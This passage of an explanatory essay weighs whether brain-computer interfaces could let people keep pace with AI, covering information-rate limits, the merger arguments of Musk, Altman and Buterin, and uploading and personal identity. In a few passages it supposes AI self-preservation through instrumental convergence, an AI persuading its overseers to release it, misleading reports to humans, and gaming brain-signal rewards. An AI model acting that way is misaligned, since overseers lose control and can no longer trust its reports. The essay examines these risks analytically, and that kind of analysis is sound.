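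Zheng and Meister think the main limit is in the brain, and that no interface will remove it. One of their examples is the advanced typist in the table. They count only what affects the text, not how hard she strikes each key or whether she blinks, and get 10 bits a second.

Finger movements might slow a person down, so it helps to look at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and in one record solve the competitor studied it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and someone who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. Professional players of the video game StarCraft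 act at about 10 bits a second.

The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits a second, or 100 million times as much. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person manages. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation for this, but they think it matters that people pursue one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though they would gain a great deal from considering them all at once.

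Many people feel that their minds contain far more than they can express through speech or typing, a feeling Zheng and Meister call "the Musk illusion". They argue that because we could have any one of about a thousand different thoughts at a given moment, it seems as if we could have all of them at once. They predict that even with a Neuralink implant, Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could just as well use a telephone.

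### Objections

Ten bits a second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognizing objects and 39 for speech. Estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Angle prefers a range of 10 to 50. A factor of five makes little difference to a gap of 100 million, but 50 bits a second would be much more useful than 10 to someone with an implant.

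The figure also leaves out whatever people do without thinking. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, made this objection to The New York Times (2024). Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) summarizes his view that the findings on conscious tasks are "airtight", but that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Angle roughly calculates that a person's posture alone amounts to about 465 bits a second, if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and one records them 10 times a second.

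Jiang describes how both could be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only which face to turn next. The spinal cord, the cerebellum and practiced habits manage the grip and the fingers, and the cube's mechanism keeps the turn straight, so a small decision produces a complicated movement. Sauerbrei's objection therefore matters a lot to an engineer building an exoskeleton, because either the implant has to carry all those adjustments or the machine has to balance by itself. The objection has less bearing on the hope of faster thinking, since walking was never limited by how fast people think.

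Advocates can more plausibly object that all these measurements rely on what a person does or recalls. Jiang is skeptical of grand claims for implants, but concedes that a faster stream of plans or ideas could exist inside the brain, and that its size is an open question. Some indirect evidence suggests the stream isn't very fast. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their rhythms have similar frequencies. This may be because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals and brains evolved to match them. But a brain could match the speed of its muscles when controlling them and still think faster than they move, so this evidence doesn't settle the question.

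Angle largely accepts the low rate but disagrees with what Zheng and Meister conclude from it. He imagines a carnival game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralyzed player could look through a camera, answer "left" and let a robot throw. The score might be the same, but the fun of playing would be gone. Angle is right that people care about more than getting a task done, and this is a good reason to build implants that carry rich sensations. It differs from Musk's reason, because a better experience of basketball would not help anyone keep up with an AI.

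### Would a faster channel speed up thought?

Neuralink's best cursor users are about as fast as people using a mouse. Zheng and Meister would predict that, but so would someone who thinks today's hardware is the only limit. Better hardware could help distinguish these explanations. In January 2026 Musk promised a next-generation implant with "3X capability" later in the year, subject to regulators, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment*. If users' rates on the same cursor task rose to 30 bits a second, far beyond what people achieve with a mouse, a fixed limit in the brain would seem much less likely. If the implant recorded far more neurons and the rates stayed near 10 bits a second, the limit would probably be the user.

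Serruya expects the second result, and compares extra recording channels to extra USB ports, which give more access to a computer without making its processor faster. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built "a speed limit into our conscious thoughts", and that perhaps no neural engineering can get past it. He added that nobody really knows why the limit exists, which makes it hard to be sure it is permanent. Meister told the same magazine that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. That would require changing how the brain works, which a wider channel to a computer would not do.

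The same problem affects information going into the brain. The senses already deliver a billion bits a second, so Angle doubts that more input would make people think faster. An implant that wrote text directly into the mind would have to be faster than reading, the fastest way of taking in language on Zheng and Meister's list, and the person would still have to understand the text.

Even if the limit is real, an implant could reduce errors and shorten the delay between deciding and acting, because the user would not have to move a hand. AI could also infer more from each bit. OpenAI expects the software in Merge Labs' interfaces to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, and a system with enough data about its user might need only a hint. Jiang notes that people already do this with one another, since a few words between old friends can call up years of shared history.

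But this makes it difficult to say how much the person is contributing. Suppose an AI drafts a 200-word email and the user approves it in five seconds. By the measure in the table, 1,000 bits of English were sent at 200 bits a second, but the user supplied only one bit, a yes. Reading the draft carefully first would take her about a minute and bring the rate back near the usual human range. She can communicate much faster than she thinks only if she lets the AI do some of the thinking. That may suit her for routine mail, and she can already do it with a keyboard.

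Jiang points to a related problem with reading more of the brain. A better implant would detect words the user had considered and rejected, or feelings she had not chosen to express. It might correctly predict her next sentence before she had decided to say it. Jiang argues that she has to recognize and approve the sentence for it to be hers, and that she can do so only at her own pace.

### Patients and healthy users

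The limit of 10 bits a second, if it exists, hardly affects the medical case. Harrell gained a great deal from an implant that runs at about a quarter of that rate, because his alternative was speech that people could not understand. Patients are still far enough below the limit that better electrodes and decoders could help them for years.

Zheng and Meister question whether most paralyzed people need an implant, since the vast majority can speak and could dictate text or give a robot simple commands, such as "Siri: sip beer". Angle replies that not everyone wants to have a beer poured into their mouth, and that people with disabilities want to control their own movements as much as anyone else does. Each patient can weigh that desire against the risks of surgery. Zheng and Meister's advice does not apply to people who can neither speak nor move, because they cannot dictate.

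Musk expects implants to eventually augment healthy people's "intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically." Neuralink's listed trials are all for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss, so none of them tests implants in healthy people. A healthy person talking through an implant like Harrell's would speak at about a fifth of her normal speed. With a cursor like Nick's, she could point about as well as she already does with a mouse. She might like being able to do these things silently and with her hands free, but she would need brain surgery.

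## Would merging keep people from being overtaken by machines?

The best-known advocates of a merger think that machines will soon outthink people, and that people may die out or stop mattering unless the two merge. Altman, Musk and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have each made this argument, but they describe the danger differently.

### Altman and the single team

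Altman sees the danger as a fight between two species that both want to dominate, and his remedy in 2017 was "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Besides AI, he mentions another possible rival, a genetically enhanced species that might surpass ordinary people.

The argument doesn't require a machine that wants to dominate. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) gives the standard reason, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A superintelligent system would achieve almost any goal better by gathering resources and protecting itself, which could bring it into conflict with people, who also use resources and could switch it off. A machine built only to prove theorems could compete with a city for electricity. Buterin calls the idea speculative but notes that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

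The bigger gap in Altman's argument is that merging would not necessarily put everyone on one team. Humans are already a single species, and they have fought wars throughout their history. Suppose a billion people merged with AI systems made by four companies in two hostile countries. The connections would not make a user in one country care about a user in the other, and an AI system that nobody had merged with would still be outside the team. In Altman's picture, people are protected because the team's members care about one another. Merging with an AI would therefore not protect people unless the AI cared about them, and if it did, it would protect them just as well as a separate system.

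Altman has since moved some way toward this view. In 2017 he presented a successful merge as the alternative to fading away. By June 2025, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he still looked forward to fast brain-computer interfaces, but he treated plugging in as a personal choice and expected many people to live much as before. His priorities were first to get AI systems to act on what people collectively want in the long run, and then to spread access so that no person, company or country had too much. He evidently still wants the interfaces, since he co-founded Merge Labs.

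### Musk and the faster link

Musk told Axios that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into small corners of the world, sometimes literally into cages, and "that's one possible outcome for us" with AI. Neuralink's long-term aim is a symbiosis with AI that would also spread intelligence widely instead of leaving it to a monopoly. The blogger behind Wait But Why, who has written at length about Neuralink, says in Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs* that Musk thinks a high-bandwidth link to AI would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.

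*Human–AI symbiosis*, on muskwiki, quotes Musk's estimate that a person communicates less than one bit a second, averaged over a whole day, while an AI could communicate terabits a second. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he hopes implants will pass 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps reach a megabit a second within five years.

Even a link of a megabit a second would leave most of the gap between a person and an AI, and by Musk's own comparison the person would still be much like a tree. An AI sending a terabit a second could send in one second what would take more than 11 days over the megabit link. That would still be an enormous improvement on 10 bits a second, at which the same data would take over 3,000 years.

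He says an AI would get bored while it waited, but boredom is a human trait. A program can wait a week for a reply, and very fast computers already wait while people type. The delay matters only if someone loses by it, such as a company whose rival doesn't wait.

Musk has a better argument about aims. He often describes the brain as an old limbic system that produces urges and emotions, and a cortex on top that thinks and plans. The cortex is much cleverer, but much of its effort goes into satisfying the limbic system's urges. He suggests AI could become a third layer that serves the other two, and that a higher-bandwidth link to people's brains would help it follow their collective will. Musk is right that a simpler system can direct a cleverer one, though neuroscientists would not divide the brain so neatly.

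But the cortex and the limbic system grew from the same genes, share a blood supply and die together. A cortex that didn't respond to hunger would soon die. The AI layer would be trained by a company and run in a data center, and it could keep running after its user died. A faster connection between them would not make the AI's survival depend on the user's.

### Buterin and the tighter loop

Buterin worries about human irrelevance as well as extinction. He asked people which depiction of a future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in, and by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort alongside immensely intelligent AIs called Minds. Buterin thinks the people in these books are pets, because the Minds are in charge and humans who do something important are usually acting on a Mind's behalf.

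Buterin doesn't believe humans could keep giving the orders, as they do in *Star Trek*. The person in command would be less intelligent than the computer and know less, so a civilization that insisted on human control would lose to one that didn't. The computer might also persuade people to release it. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. He thinks they could probably get the child to sign a paper freeing them if they had enough time to talk.

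He first considers two alternatives to merging. One is to put a single world body in charge of superintelligent AI. In all nine of the small online polls he ran on this, most people preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any one group monopolize it. The other is to have many competing AIs hold one another in check. Ethereum relies on a similar balance, and he says it took deliberate effort to reduce the most widely used version of one piece of its software from over 70 percent of the network to under 45 percent. He doubts that such a balance would hold among machines that can improve themselves.

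Buterin expects someone to build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and argues that "no combination of humans using tools with their hands" could compete with it. He therefore wants people to merge with machines in stages, through increasingly close interaction. The first stage is already here, in drawing programs that let an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture instead of producing it from one request. Next would come brain-computer interfaces, which he says would cut the exchange from seconds to milliseconds, then changes to the biology of the brain, and eventually mind uploading. McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives a similar program the slogan "bci/acc" and argues that the answer to superintelligent AI is superintelligent humans.

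Buterin's argument is the most careful of the three, because he says what else might work and why he doubts it, but its weak point is the second stage.

### How much time would an implant save?

Suppose an AI system does a job in 10,000 steps of a millisecond each. On its own, it finishes in 10 seconds. If one step in a hundred also needs a second of human judgment, the 100 judgments add 100 seconds, and the job takes 110 seconds, or eleven times as long.

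| Human judgments in the job | Time if machine steps take 1 millisecond | Time if they take 0.1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| 1 | 11 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 100 | 110 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,010 seconds | 1,001 seconds |

If the machine becomes ten times as fast, the pair that makes 100 judgments saves only 9 seconds and now takes 101 times as long as the machine alone. This is an example of Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. Licklider would have faced the same limit once a computer had taken over the tasks that filled 85 percent of his thinking time.

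An implant would help a little. If moving a hand and clicking took 0.3 seconds of each judgment, and the implant removed all of that, the job would take 80 seconds instead of 110. Musk had this kind of gain in mind when he predicted, according to Fortune, that an implant user would outperform a professional gamer within a year or two because of faster reactions. A tenth of a second can decide a video game match. In the example, though, the person still spends 70 seconds thinking. Buterin's milliseconds cover communication between the brain and the machine, but not the time she needs to decide.

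There are partial ways around this. The machine could work on something else while it waits, which gets more done in a day but does not finish this job any sooner. A hundred people could each make one judgment at the same time, but only if no judgment depended on an earlier one, and in a negotiation or a battle most judgments would.

For a merged person to keep up with machines, either the machine has to consult the brain less often or the brain has to think faster. Only Buterin's last stages, biological enhancement and uploading, might change how fast a person thinks. If his argument works, it is mainly an argument for uploading, with the implant as a step along the way. The person would then be taking a much bigger risk to survive, because the upload might no longer be her.

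### Bostrom's doubts about implants

Nick Bostrom discussed brain-computer interfaces in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists brain-computer interfaces, better biological brains and well-organized networks as three further routes to superintelligence. Bostrom did not expect much from implants as an enhancement.

His first reason was the medical risk. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can shift. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A person with a severe disability might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return.

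Bostrom also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits from computers outside their bodies. Anders Sandberg, who worked with him at Oxford, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that an implant supplying only information would have to be a lot better than a phone or a screen. He can more easily imagine people wanting an implant that controlled their weight.

Finally, like Angle, Bostrom doubted that more input would make people think much faster. The parts of the brain that interpret the input would also have to improve, and they make up almost the whole brain. An artificial replacement for all of that would be a human-level AI, and Bostrom argued that there would then be no need to house it in a skull.

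The medical objection could weaken. Surgeons may get better at the operation, and the effects of deep stimulation in people who are already ill are a poor guide to what a thin recording device would do to a healthy person. The second objection is stronger for getting information into the brain than for getting it out. People read much faster than they type, so even healthy people might benefit from a better way to get information out.

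Advocates can answer the third objection by saying that machines may spend years doing some of the brain's work better than the brain and some of it worse, and that a hybrid could outperform either alone during that time. That seems right, and it fits chess between 1998 and 2014 fairly well. But the argument from survival needs a lasting advantage. An add-on that could do enough of the thinking to keep its owner level with a superintelligence would be close to a superintelligence itself, and it is hard to see what the owner would contribute.

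### Would the interface arrive in time?

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, said that merging looked like a false hope. He said that very dangerous AI not merged with a human might well exist within five or ten years, and that brain-computer interfaces would probably take longer. Kurzweil also predicts that human-level AI will arrive before the merger.

Elsewhere in the interview, Buterin discusses how a lead among rival AIs changes over time. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts twice as strong stays twice as strong. But if an AI's growth rate rises as it gets stronger, a small lead keeps widening. By the same reasoning, people who joined with AI a few years after the first superintelligence appeared might never catch up with it.

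One remedy is to slow AI down until the interfaces are ready, and judging by Buterin's polls, a delay might be popular. But if people could hold AI back for 20 years while surgeons perfected an implant, they would already have solved much of the problem the implant is meant to solve. A temporary delay could still be worth having if the merger then made people permanently safe. However, if merging depends on a delay, advocates can't offer it as a substitute for restraint, as they often seem to do.

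The other remedy, Kurzweil's, is to have superhuman AI design the interface. If people stayed safe until the interface was ready, something other than merging must have protected them.

This objection is strongest against people who think superintelligence is close. Someone who expects AI to stall for decades can reply that there is plenty of time, but then has less reason to rush healthy people into surgery. Buterin concedes he could be "totally wrong" about the path to human superintelligence and thinks researchers should explore about ten paths at once.

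### What if the machine has bad aims?

A person is already fairly safe working beside an AI system that shares her aims. If its aims differ from hers, connecting it to her brain gives it another way to influence her. Similarly, an adult could talk the eight-year-old in the story into signing through ordinary conversation, but would find it even easier with a device that showed how the child reacted to each word and could send signals back.

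Buterin accepts that brain-computer interfaces are dangerous because they could involve "literally reading and writing to people's minds". He would like an open-source movement with security expertise to lead their development, rather than companies that keep their designs secret. Outsiders could then inspect a device's software for ways to spy on its owner. Openness would help less with checking an AI model's aims, because the model learns its behavior in training and nobody can simply read that behavior from its billions of numbers.

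The people who control the machine may also have bad aims. *Brain-computer interfaces*, an entry on an effective altruism site, describes the argument that such devices could make lasting totalitarianism significantly more likely. If a government could detect disloyal thoughts, it could move against people before they acted on them.

A passage on war and repression in *My techno-optimism* strengthens this worry. Buterin credits human beings in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars and saving lives during the Holocaust, and he fears that robot armies would remove that check on dictators. A soldier can act as a check because he can think an order over and refuse it. The more his thinking depends on the system that gives the order, the less of a check his agreement provides. So the tight loop between humans and computers that Buterin wants for speed could weaken this human safeguard.

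On aims, he argues that human feedback at each step gives developers less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, so the AI has less chance to act against human values. He mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI's planning, acting and interpreting into separate components and have a variety of people give feedback between them. This is a sensible safety measure, and it could work through an ordinary screen. But each point of feedback adds another second to the 10,000-step job, so the people who most need to check the machine will fall furthest behind a rival who doesn't check.

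### A bird inside an airplane

Wiblin also objected that the human brain would probably slow down any computer it merged with. An engineer who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build the aircraft around a live bird, because a jet engine is so much more powerful that the bird could only slow it down. If so, the pressure that makes companies and countries adopt AI in the first place would also make them drop the person. The only way to prevent this would be to ban AI that has no human attached, which Wiblin thought would be very hard.

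Buterin answered that intelligence, unlike flying, is not easy to define. He said much success in life comes from political games of bluffing, signaling and detecting bluffs, which humans evolved to play. He added that AI developers are already building the airplane around the bird by training their systems on huge amounts of text and video that people made.

The training data are evidence that human thought was useful for building AI, but not that a living person would be useful while the AI is running. Aircraft designers also learned a lot from birds, but planes fly without help from birds.

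Buterin's point about politics is more promising. Voters may want a human president, and a patient may want to hear her diagnosis from a human. As long as people hold power and money, being human will be an advantage in dealing with them. But this advantage depends on people having power and money, so it can't also ensure that they keep them.

Buterin also uses this kind of argument. He says the *Star Trek* future is unstable because a civilization that insists on human control will lose to one that doesn't. A civilization that insists on having a human brain in every important machine would have the same handicap. He thinks merging is necessary because only a very powerful world government could stop every small group with a few processors from building superintelligence. Those groups could just as easily build a superintelligence with no human part. Unless the human part stays useful, or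 some authority can enforce a rule that keeps it there, the competition that forces people to merge with machines will later remove them.

He told Wiblin that he took this fear seriously. They discussed *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of uploaded people. Uploads can copy themselves, so their numbers grow until most earn barely enough to pay for the computers they run on. Buterin wondered whether such an economy would select for minds that were less and less conscious. In that world, he said, his first instinct might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99 percent of the speed of light. If he is right to worry, people might still have to compete after uploading.

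### Could people just set the goals?

Advocates can fairly reply that people don't need to approve every hundredth step, as they do in the 110-second job. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball imagines everyone as the chief executive of an organization of ten AI workers, then 100, then 1,000. A person's achievements would depend less on her technical skills than on the number and quality of her goals. If she made only one judgment in 10,000 steps, the job would take 11 seconds, only slightly longer than the machine would take alone.

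Having people set goals for machines keeps a role for people, but it weakens the case for implants. A goal that takes 50 words to state contains about 250 bits, by Zheng and Meister's estimate, and a person could say it aloud in under 20 seconds. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* quotes Neuralink's DJ Seo, who hopes users will speak to AI models "at the speed of thought" and perhaps hear the replies through earphones. The article says it is hard to imagine a more pointless technology. That is unfair to anyone who cannot speak, but for a healthy person who gives a few large orders a day, a faster way to give them would save a few seconds out of hours of machine work.

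To set goals, a chief executive also has to know what her organization could do and whether it has done what she asked, and she learns most of this from her staff's reports. If the staff are far more intelligent than she is and work a thousand times faster, she may not notice a misleading report. Ball himself expects the AI systems to interact in complex ways that people may not understand in detail. The arrangement works if the systems faithfully pursue the goals they receive, which a faster link does not ensure.

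Ball is comforted by a passage in which Alexis de Tocqueville observes that when every career is open to everyone, each person has vast hopes but finds that his equals limit him on all sides. If everyone has 1,000 AI workers, nobody can use them to rule the rest. This may well protect people from one another, but it doesn't affect whether people as a group can keep up with their AI workers.

### Learning human values from the brain

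An interface might help make AI systems faithful. Developers often train AI models on ratings that show which of two answers a person preferred, but not how sure she was or what bothered her about the other one. Brain recordings might supply some of that information. Ball suggests that an AI with enough brain data could describe what a user wants better than the user can. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the 2024 paper that estimated how fast neural recording has grown, also examines proposals to fine-tune AI systems on brain data.

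If a user clicks "approve" on an AI assistant's plan while her brain shows activity that usually goes with doubt, the assistant could ask her to look again. Detecting that activity might not require surgery. Ball mentions electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and researchers at Meta who used magnetic recordings from outside the head to guess which objects people were picturing.

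A recording of a person's brain activity doesn't show which of her reactions she endorses. Someone giving up smoking craves a cigarette and also wants to be rid of the craving. An AI that learned from the craving alone would get her values backward, so researchers would still have to ask her. A system trained to produce a brain signal associated with approval might also learn to trigger the signal without doing anything she would approve of, especially if it could stimulate her brain through an implant. And an AI could know exactly what people want without helping them get it, as swindlers often do.

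Even so, this proposal avoids the timing objection better than the others do. Researchers could collect recordings from a few hundred volunteers while AI was still manageable, and nobody else would need an implant. They could test the proposal by training two copies of a model, one on people's ratings and the other on the same ratings plus recordings of the raters' brains, and seeing which copy better predicted the choices those people made after careful thought. If the recordings helped, brain-computer interfaces would have made people safer by improving a separate AI rather than by merging people with it.

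### Chalmers and the four options

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers, who wrote *The extended mind* with Clark, asked how people would fit into a world that already contained AI far more intelligent than they were. He saw four options. The first is extinction. The second is isolation, in which people live apart from the machines, and he thought this would mean shutting themselves off from progress. The third is inferiority, in which people live among the machines as lesser beings. He suspected that this would be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and that it would make human lives much less significant. The fourth is integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

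Chalmers favored integration. He argued that to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run, people would likely have to give up their biological core entirely, either by replacing the brain piece by piece or by uploading.

Since Chalmers argues by elimination, the case for integration depends on how bad the other options are. Extinction is plainly bad, but people disagree about inferiority. Wiblin told Buterin that he had enjoyed being a child, kept safe by adults whose activities he didn't understand, and could imagine adjusting to something similar under the care of AI. Buterin replied that plenty of people would rather live a harsher life as a lion than a peaceful one as a sheep, and pointed to those who have made ten million dollars and still don't retire. Wiblin suspected that such people are just more visible than those who are content with a quiet life. Chalmers had left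 some room for Wiblin's view, because he thought people might accept AI companions whose main concern was human interests.

Some people might merge with machines while others stayed as they were. Ball hopes that people will be able to opt out for medical, family or religious reasons, but this is also what worries him most, because he doubts that markets alone would allow it. His worry is justified, because if competition makes merging necessary for survival, anyone who declines will suffer badly.

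Chalmers's version avoids the objections about speed and Bostrom's metal casing, because no slow brain remains to hold the machine back. The objection about timing still applies, since replacing a brain is much harder than adding an implant to one, and Chalmers was describing a world that already had superintelligent machines. Uploads could also still compete with one another or with AI that was never human. If the machines were friendly and the competition mild, people would have time to try integration, and it could be a fine way to live among them. But people would need protection from hostile machines long before anyone could offer them an upload.

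## Would the merged being still be the same person, and still human?

If people have to give up their biological brains to keep pace with machines, as Chalmers argues in *Mind Uploading* (2014), it matters a great deal whether they survive the change. Suppose a woman checks into a clinic, and years later a being with an artificial brain comes home with her memories and sense of humor. Even if it says it feels fine, her husband might wonder whether it is his wife or a very good copy of someone who has died.

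### One neuron at a time

The usual argument that a person could survive the merger starts with replacing one of her neurons with a tiny device that receives and sends the same signals the neuron did. She notices nothing, and hardly anyone would say that she has died, since people lose neurons all the time. Devices then replace her other neurons one at a time until none are left. If no single step killed her, it seems that she must still be there at the end.

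In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined moving a person's mind into a computer gradually. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake, scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the program. When he can no longer tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient is still thinking, but in a computer.

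Kurzweil argues that our bodies already replace their own material. Nautilus quotes him as saying that even neurons change all of their molecules within a month, and that he is like the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He overstates the turnover, because the DNA in most of the brain's neurons is about as old as the person. Still, it would be odd if our survival depended on those particular molecules. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the body replaces molecules with others of the same kind inside a living cell, whereas a chip is a different kind of thing from a neuron.

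In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil noticed that gradually replacing a brain would end with the same artificial brain that engineers could have built from a scan. But he was reluctant to say that a copy built from a scan would be him.

Chalmers imagines tiny robots that each attach to a neuron, learn to simulate it and then take over its work. He turns the idea into a formal argument about a man called Dave, who has 1 percent of his brain replaced each month for 100 months. If Dave is the same person after each month as before it, then the wholly artificial Dave at the end is the original Dave, because if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. (The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even this leisurely schedule means replacing more than 300 of them every second for over eight years.)

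Arguments of this form can fail. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, but removing grain after grain eventually leaves no heap. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and the procedure kills Dave gradually. Chalmers accepts that this is possible, but asks why anyone should believe it of Dave and not of people whose brains replace their matter naturally.

### Would the artificial brain be conscious?

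Dave would have little reason to want the procedure if the result had no experiences. Chalmers considers whether Dave's consciousness could vanish suddenly or fade along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would end all his experience, which Chalmers thinks is extremely unlikely. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white, but he would still insist that colors were as vivid as ever, because the devices send the same signals as the neurons did and so he would speak and act as before. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that Dave would most plausibly stay fully conscious throughout.

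This assumes that a device can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters to the rest of the brain. Chalmers admits that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but points out that we have no idea how neurons could be conscious either.

Schneider prefers to wait for evidence on whether chips can support consciousness. If they cannot, a person who replaced the wrong parts of their brain would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves as before but feels nothing. She adds in Scientific American that consciousness might then limit how far people could augment themselves. An AI system would not have this limit, so people who wanted to stay conscious could not keep up with it by adding chips.

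Schneider thinks a "chip test" could show whether chips can support consciousness. In the test, described in *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020), surgeons put chips into parts of the brain responsible for conscious experience, and researchers ask the patients whether anything is missing. This could expose a bad chip, but a patient whose chip sent exactly the same signals as the original tissue would say nothing was missing whether or not that was true. Moravec's button has the same flaw. The test could reassure people who already think a perfect imitation of a brain would be conscious, but it could not refute anyone who doubts it.

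### The copy and the original

Chalmers also gives a case that points the other way. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would presumably keep Dave's house and friends because he is Dave, while DigiDave is a newcomer who remembers Dave's life. In *Mindscan*, the original Jake Sullivan learns the same thing when he climbs out of the scanner and still has his brain condition.

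Now suppose the scanner destroys the brain as it works. The computer receives the same information as before and runs the same program. If DigiDave was not Dave while BioDave was alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson doubts that anyone could move to a computer. If technicians can copy the information in a brain to one computer, they can copy it to two. Both of the resulting people would have an equal claim to be the original person, but they cannot both be him, since one person cannot be two. Each computer would receive the same information as it would if it were the only one, so Olson sees no reason to think that a single copy would be the original person either.

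He illustrates a related problem with a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to ask Wittgenstein the questions about his work that have accumulated since he died in 1951. Its members fear that this would traumatize him, so they decide to question a replica instead. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract foreign visitors. But both societies would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so nothing could make one result Wittgenstein and the other a replica.

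### What makes someone the same person?

A person seems to survive having their brain gradually replaced with artificial parts, but not having it copied, even though both processes can end with the same artificial brain. Which impression to trust depends on what it takes for a person to continue existing.

On a biological account, a person lasts as long as her living brain or body does. Scanning her brain therefore could not move her into a computer, and gradually replacing her biological parts would kill her at some point, even if nobody could say exactly when.

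On a psychological account, a person continues to exist as long as her later memories, beliefs and character traits grow out of earlier ones in the right way, even if her brain changes completely. To avoid the problem of two copies, defenders usually add that she must have only one successor. But this makes even a harmless scan fatal if someone uses it to create a second person, because she would have two successors. Olson remarks that, for all he knows, Martians are scanning him right now, in which case he could cease to exist mid-sentence without any change in his body or thoughts.

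In another version, a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. If BioDave is alive, he is Dave; otherwise, DigiDave is. That matches most people's reactions, but whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on what happened to someone else in another room.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that when we care about surviving, we should care about psychological connectedness and continuity rather than about being numerically the same person. He called the two together "relation R". Connectedness consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. It is strong if a person on one day and a person on another share at least half as many of these connections as hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

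Relation R can hold between one person and two successors. If Dave has it to both BioDave and DigiDave, both preserve what matters in his survival, even though he is identical to at most one of them. Parfit thought that dying while a replica lived on was about as good as ordinary survival. Jake Sullivan, who has just learned that the healthy android is not him, is not comforted by the thought that it will live on.

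Assuming that the artificial brain is conscious, the accounts give these results:

| What has to continue | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the brain unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain or body | The person dies at some point | The person dies | The original is the person |
| Psychology, with only one successor | The person survives | The person survives | Neither is the person |
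| Closest successor | The person survives | The person survives | The original is the person |
| Relation R | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both |

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 percent accepted or leaned toward a psychological account and 17 percent a biological one. The survey also asked about a teleporter that destroys a traveler and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent leaned toward calling this survival and 31 percent toward calling it death.

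### Does the speed of the change matter?

Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual replacement, but would hesitate before letting a scanner destroy his brain. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene think this preference makes no sense. Weber sets out their argument in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. Replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second would take around 1,000 days. Engineers could speed this up until they replaced the whole brain at once, and there is no obvious rate at which the patient would start to die. Replacing the whole brain at once gives the same result as building an artificial brain from a scan. Wiley and Koene conclude that people survive either both procedures or neither.

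Weber answers that speed matters for ordinary objects too. A tree can replace its parts over the years and remain the same tree, but if someone destroyed all its cells and put new ones there a moment later, it would be a new tree. He explains the difference by what causes an object's state. When its parts change slowly, its state at each moment comes largely from its own state a moment before, but after a sudden replacement, its state comes from whatever made the new parts. Similarly, Dave's brain would keep producing its own next state throughout a slow replacement, whereas the state of a brain built from a scan would come from a machine.

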